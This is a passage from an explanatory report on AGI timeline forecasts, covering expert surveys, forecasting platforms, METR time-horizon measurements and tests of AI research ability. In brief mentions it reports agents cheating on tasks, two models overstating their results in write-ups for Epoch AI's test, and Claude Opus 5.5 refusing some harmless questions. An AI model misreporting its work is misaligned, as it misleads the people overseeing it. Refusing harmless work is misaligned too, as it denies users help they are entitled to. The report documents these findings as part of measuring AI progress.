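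The predictions that have held up concern learning on the job, household robots, and judgement in work where results arrive slowly. In these areas a model can't practise millions of times against an easy, reliable check, so the optimists' own account of reinforcement learning implies slower progress.

Some sceptics predicted only that scaling up *language models* would never produce AGI. It is now hard to say what evidence would refute that prediction, since the leading systems combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, tools and long-running notes. If the sceptics meant pretraining alone, GPT-4.5's disappointing score supports their prediction.

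## Expert surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

None of these arguments gives a date by itself, so researchers have been asking experts to weigh them against each other since at least 2009. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023 and published the results in early 2024. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their answers are now mostly of historical interest because reasoning models and useful agents came later, but two of the questions exposed a problem that affects every forecast of this kind.

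### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put two questions about human-level AI to random subsets of the researchers. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both, respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

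| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks. Respondents were supposed to ignore slow adoption, so it can't explain the gap.

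Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference. One possible explanation is the order of the questions. People in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a midwife will probably give a later date than somebody who has only been thinking about "tasks".

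The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

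To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. These judgements matter most for distant dates. The year 2116 was 93 years away, but the question only covered 50 years, so that date depends partly on how the curves continue where nobody gave an answer. The same survey could be quoted as giving 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the researchers' date for AGI.

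The sample was better than critics often assume. AI Impacts sent a vague invitation to about 20,000 researchers and paid people to respond, and 15% took part. According to its *FAQ*, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given somewhat earlier dates. Selection was a bigger problem in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that such people might be predisposed to expect AGI early.

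### What later panels expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey (AAAI (2025)). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. People usually quote the result, highlighted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

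This forecast is about a method and has no date. A respondent could call scaling unlikely to work and still expect AGI in 2028, if she thought somebody would soon invent what scaling lacks. It is also unclear which approaches counted as "current". Companies had only recently begun to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, and a respondent who was thinking only of pretraining might give a different answer today.

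The most careful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events.

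The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

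The median expert answered 2050, but only on the assumption that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On the same assumption, the experts also put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which works out to 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

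A median also doesn't show that experts disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found in the panel's first results that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. In July 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. The criteria for both questions are much more specific than these names.

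For weak generality, a single system has to do all of the following, and also be able to explain how it does them:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

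The Decoder describes this as the level of a typical college graduate.

The "general" question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects with 90% average accuracy, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, so a system that could do every desk job but couldn't control a robot would not qualify.

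The median for the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was December 2026 in late 2024 and has since moved nine months later, even though the models improved enormously. The criteria are probably the cause, since no company has much reason to make its best model play a game from 1984 under these exact conditions. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 in February 2025. A year later it was April 2033, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, but by July 2026 it had moved most of the way back towards 2030.

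### Dates from people in the field

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Kanchwala quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". In November Shane Legg gave *minimal* AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI only has to match what most people can typically do. Legg's earlier estimate was 50% by 2028, and The Decoder reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. That would put full AGI in the early 2030s, so Hassabis now seems to expect it sooner than Legg does, even though Legg's date sounds earlier.

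The last of the nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that Benaich gives no definition. This is odd because he grades his own predictions each year, and without a definition he could give this one any grade. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

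Committed sceptics seldom offer dates. They tend to say that language models will never reach AGI, which is hard to check at any particular time. Gary Marcus is an exception, because his bet with Miles Brundage has a deadline. He loses if AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, though he could win even if minimal AGI exists by then.

### The AI 2027 revisions

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought this course of events was the most likely, though their median dates were later. They have since published a series of revisions, which the press often treats as a single date moving back and forth.

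In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on their quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%.

By August they were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

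Their simplest model is easy to follow. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that u − 1 doubles every D months. Then

months until an automated coder = D × log₂[(u needed − 1) ÷ (u now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027, and one of 8 months gives mid-2029. Nobody knows the doubling time precisely, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

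The biggest revision came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

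This change is large enough to warrant caution about the new dates. In August, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland's median for automating *coding* was then 2030, but three months later he expected the automation of AI research as a whole, a harder milestone, in 2027. The change came mainly from one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. Most of Lifland and colleagues' other extrapolations point to late 2027 or mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same recent data.

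### Which forecasts really conflict?

One way to tell whether forecasts with different dates conflict is to write down what would have to be true for each to be correct, using the plumbing company and its bookkeeper as an example.

| Forecast | What must be true by then | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: 65% before 2028 | One agent can do the mental tasks most people can do, so it could probably learn the plumbing company's books about as well as an ordinary new hire | It is better than a good accountant, or cheaper |
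| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually everything, and could replace the bookkeeper, the accountant and the company's lawyer | Anyone outside the AI company can use it |
| LEAP experts: about 20% by 2039 | A system on the market beats nine in ten professionals at 90% of desk tasks in every such job, at up to five times the cost, and most of the panel agrees | Any firm has replaced its staff |

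Legg and the LEAP experts don't contradict each other, because an agent as capable as a typical person could exist for many years before anything outperformed most lawyers at nearly all of their work.

Lifland and colleagues do contradict the LEAP experts. AI that dominates top experts would easily meet LEAP's standard of ability. Both forecasts could be right only if such a system stayed off the market, or cost more than five times as much as people, for over a decade. Either could last a year or two, but competition makes ten years unlikely. The forecasts may differ partly because the LEAP experts answered before Astra, the solution to Navier–Stokes and METR's estimate.

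Legg also disagrees with Lifland's group, though you can't see this from their percentages. If full AGI arrives at least three years after minimal AGI, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is very unlikely before 2028.

So a common definition would remove one of the two apparent conflicts and reveal another that the percentages don't show. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, that definitions cause some of the disagreement but far from all of it. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the rest to differing views on whether current methods are enough, how fast AI spreads, and how fast it improves once it does AI research. The dispute between Lifland's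 group and Legg seems largely about the last of these.

Sarma and colleagues also make a mistake that shows how easily definitions are misreported. They write that the AI Impacts question about full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to ignore adoption.

### How well have forecasters done?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but forecasters have made many shorter-term predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares a number of these predictions, including his own, with what happened.

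| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
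| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd predicted higher scores on the two benchmarks than most people did, so the typical forecaster was further off. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd gave a 7% chance. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

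An event with a 10% chance should sometimes happen, so a single surprise proves little. The stronger evidence is that nearly all the errors are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because faster progress since 2024 would make all of these forecasts too low. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions from 2016 about specific tasks, and for 15 of them the expected dates had moved later by the 2020s.

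In Todd's comparison, company leaders forecast better than their reputation suggests. He thinks that if they said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months was a good guess. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives prominent forecasters a much worse record, with one hit and four misses among the five predictions settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but nearly right by Todd's standard. The ledger is also a selection of the most highly publicized predictions, and five is a tiny sample.

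Hinton's mistake was about a profession, while predictions about the wider economy have a different record from predictions about benchmarks. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The mathematics results don't show that all slow forecasts are wrong. The LEAP experts may have predicted far too little progress on FrontierMath and still be right that a system meeting their commercial definition is decades away.

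Forecasters have different incentives. Executives who expect AGI soon are often raising money to build it. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon makes a pause seem more urgent, although they also published an unflattering grade for their own scenario. Academics whose methods have lost out to language models have some reason to hope that scaling will fail. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he benefits if people conclude that the sceptics were too slow. These incentives don't settle who is right, but a forecast that goes against its author's interests deserves a little more weight.

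### What a planner can use a forecast for

Some preparations take longer than the warning time that measuring AI's current impact would give. Suppose a government needs ten years to redesign training for office workers. The redesign costs $1 billion, and needing it but not having it would cost $8 billion. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of needing it by the late 2030s is above one in eight.

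If we use LEAP's definition of AGI as a stand-in for needing the new training, its experts put the chance at about 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues put it much higher. Their forecasts differ by a decade or more, but the government should start preparing under either one. If being unprepared would cost only $3 billion, the chance would have to reach 33% to justify starting, and the disagreement would affect the decision. Even an accurate figure for current unemployment among bookkeepers wouldn't be enough to settle the decision in either case.

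The calculation also needs an estimate of how quickly firms would adopt the system, which a date for AGI doesn't include. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help decision-makers judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the date would change if investment fell or countries agreed to slow down.

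For plans that can wait, they suggest deciding in advance which observations would prompt a rethink, such as AI completing without help software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Someone planning for AGI in 2050 should revise the plan if either happens.

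## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Researchers already track something close to both warning signs that Sarma and colleagues suggested. The best-known figures come from METR, the evaluation group whose estimate for Anthropic moved the AI 2027 forecasts. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

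### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because it is hard to tell what a benchmark score means outside the benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much.
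2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the length of the task and p is the chance that the agent completes it. α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how sharply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For GPT-4 it was about four minutes.

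A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, than like a large batch of short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

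### How far away is a month-long task?

By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore tested models on longer and harder tasks. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

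A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend continues,

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

and 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each take about 9.5 months. An AI would then complete month-long software tasks half the time by September 2027. Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation, made in March 2025, was that AI would be able to automate many such tasks within five years.

How soon AI systems could do month-long tasks depends heavily on how quickly the length of task they can complete doubles. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At a doubling time of seven months, month-long tasks would be about a year and a half away.

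In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, made a good argument that the fast pace wouldn't last. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute and could no longer grow so quickly. It estimated the current pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown had not appeared by November, though it could still come in 2027.

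A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Few companies would keep a contractor who failed at half of what they gave him. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This has the same form as LeCun's formula for errors in long answers, but h comes from real attempts, so it already allows for mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. With h at 27 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 23 minutes.

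METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so requiring higher reliability delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. The table shows how many months after November 2026 an AI can do 167-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 11 | 18 | 38 |
| 7 months | 18 | 30 | 61 |

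The last column is the least reliable because METR has not measured 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The starting point of 27 hours is uncertain too. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test the effect of this kind of uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the projected date for month-long tasks by a little over four months in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers,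 which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time as well.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth in the chart easier to achieve, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so it can't explain the pace since then. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply between 27 and 167 hours.

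Simple extrapolation has been fairly accurate so far. When the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been too low. The 27-hour horizon from November is close to her original forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

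### What happens when AI companies delegate real work

METR chooses its tasks, while researchers at an AI company delegate whatever they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished these delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the success rates for two lengths of task. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month gives rough horizons for this work.

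| | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve through two points can't give precise estimates, especially at 16 minutes, which is far below the lengths OpenAI reported. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over the year, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

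Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks data like these discredit the famous charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates that others derived from METR's data and Epoch AI's capability index. The estimated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models. Naam's figures imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, close to the one in the table.

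He is right that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tasks are. But some of the gap comes from the derived estimates, one of which put the leading models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. METR's own measurements in November put even the 50% horizon no higher than that. He also has to answer the objection that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. If one request in five is impossible or hopelessly unclear, no agent or person can reach 80%.

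The kind of task seems to matter as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. OpenAI had announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But that description doesn't specify how often it succeeds, and in October the agents failed at about two-thirds of the tasks of four to eight hours.

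OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if checking its output is quick.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Sarma and colleagues' threshold of half may therefore be close. But Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, and leading a task under supervision is less than automating it.

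Outsiders can't easily check how much this speeds up progress. The estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) stresses METR's conclusion that there is no visible bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Because of the redactions, readers mostly have to take this conclusion on trust. In a separate pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

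### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Most of the tasks researchers delegate to AI are engineering. Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, which people in the field call taste. They have usually said that taste is what humans will contribute once AI writes the code.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested taste separately from programming skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

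This result weakens the case that only humans will have research taste, but the test gives the model its research question. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had devised and the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

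Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much they invented. All tests of invention have this problem, so someone has to find a new unpublished discovery to test each generation of models.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already investigated in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a tiny sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question.

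These results are compatible. Opus 5.5 may be excellent at deciding which experiment to run next on a defined problem, while older models were poor at finding a new idea or knowing when an answer was good enough. The models in Epoch AI's test had stronger successors by the time the test came out, so the low scores reflect models' weaknesses in mid-2026 more than their weaknesses now. A more informative experiment would give Opus 5.5 a problem like Epoch AI's whose human solution is still secret.

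In July, METR (2026) proposed another way to compare people with agents, based on cost. The method plots how much improvement each dollar buys from human researchers, counting wages and experiments, and from agents, counting the cost of running them. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two curves cross and people become better value.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR had previously found that agents do simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Because this measure has no maximum score, better models can't exhaust it the way they exhausted METR's older tasks.

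### Consistency on easy tasks

A model that can do a hard task once may still fail at an easy one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

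Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. For each question they wrote four variants that changed details such as names or layout but not the difficulty, making a family of five. They discarded a family if fewer than three out of four people solved its original question, or if it turned out to be ambiguous or flawed. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions.

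On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was very good at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, fell from 91% on a single try to 63% on this measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

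If each of Opus's answers had an independent 91% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right less than a quarter of the time. It does much better because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer would help only with the second group.

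Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning hardly helps with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its 16-in-a-row score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on vision. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

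The study doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, less than any of the top five models, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four variants would get all four right only 68% of the time. The choice of questions was also unfair to the models, since Kelly and colleagues chose them because earlier models had got them wrong.

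People and models fail at different things. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Researchers call this mix of superhuman and weak abilities in one system *jaggedness*. It matters for Shane Legg's test of minimal AGI, in which teams spend months looking for something ordinary that the system can't do. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 2% of the questions even with four tries, or roughly 11 of the 544, so the teams wouldn't need months to find a failure. But people get some of these questions wrong too, and someone would have to decide whether miscounting overlapping keys is a failure of intelligence or just a mistake.

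### Why checkable tasks may not represent ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply or say outright that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

METR needs tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by a program so that it can time people and score agents fairly. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, so METR's tests probably cover the work that training has best prepared the models to do. The agents' performance dropped substantially when METR's staff judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automated scoring, which can pass code that a colleague would refuse to merge.

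In its November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, and are also improving, from a low level, on work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

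How much this matters for the arrival of AGI depends on whether AI is improving at a similar rate in other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a profession's horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for software but also doubles every 3.6 months, it is two years behind. If it doubles every seven months, it is almost four years behind, and if progress depends on checks that nobody can automate, it could be much further behind. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, which is evidence for the shorter delays, but the nearly flat 80% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks is evidence for the longer ones.

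The software trend is most relevant to forecasts like those of Lifland and colleagues, in which AI first automates AI research and that automation then drives further progress. METR's tasks come mainly from that kind of work. The trend is much less informative about minimal AGI, because most people can't do METR's tasks. A system could have a thousand-hour horizon in software and still fail at something most people find easy. LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, so the software figures are evidence about only a small part of it.

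Even in a desk job, the length of the longest task may be the wrong thing to measure. METR compares an agent with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, while the plumbing company's bookkeeper has years of context. Her month is also made up of hundreds of short tasks rather than one 167-hour task, and nearly all of them are well within the time horizon of current models. An agent that processes 300 invoices a month with 99% accuracy gets about three wrong, and the owner still has to find them.

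## Tests and experiments on paid work

An agent that processes the plumbing company's invoices saves time only if the owner can find its three mistakes faster than the bookkeeper could have done the whole job. He can't learn this from a score in mathematics or coding. Since 2025, researchers have built tests from work that professionals were paid to do. Others have run experiments that let only some workers use AI.

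### Documents judged by other professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's test of ordinary office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared an AI's version with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

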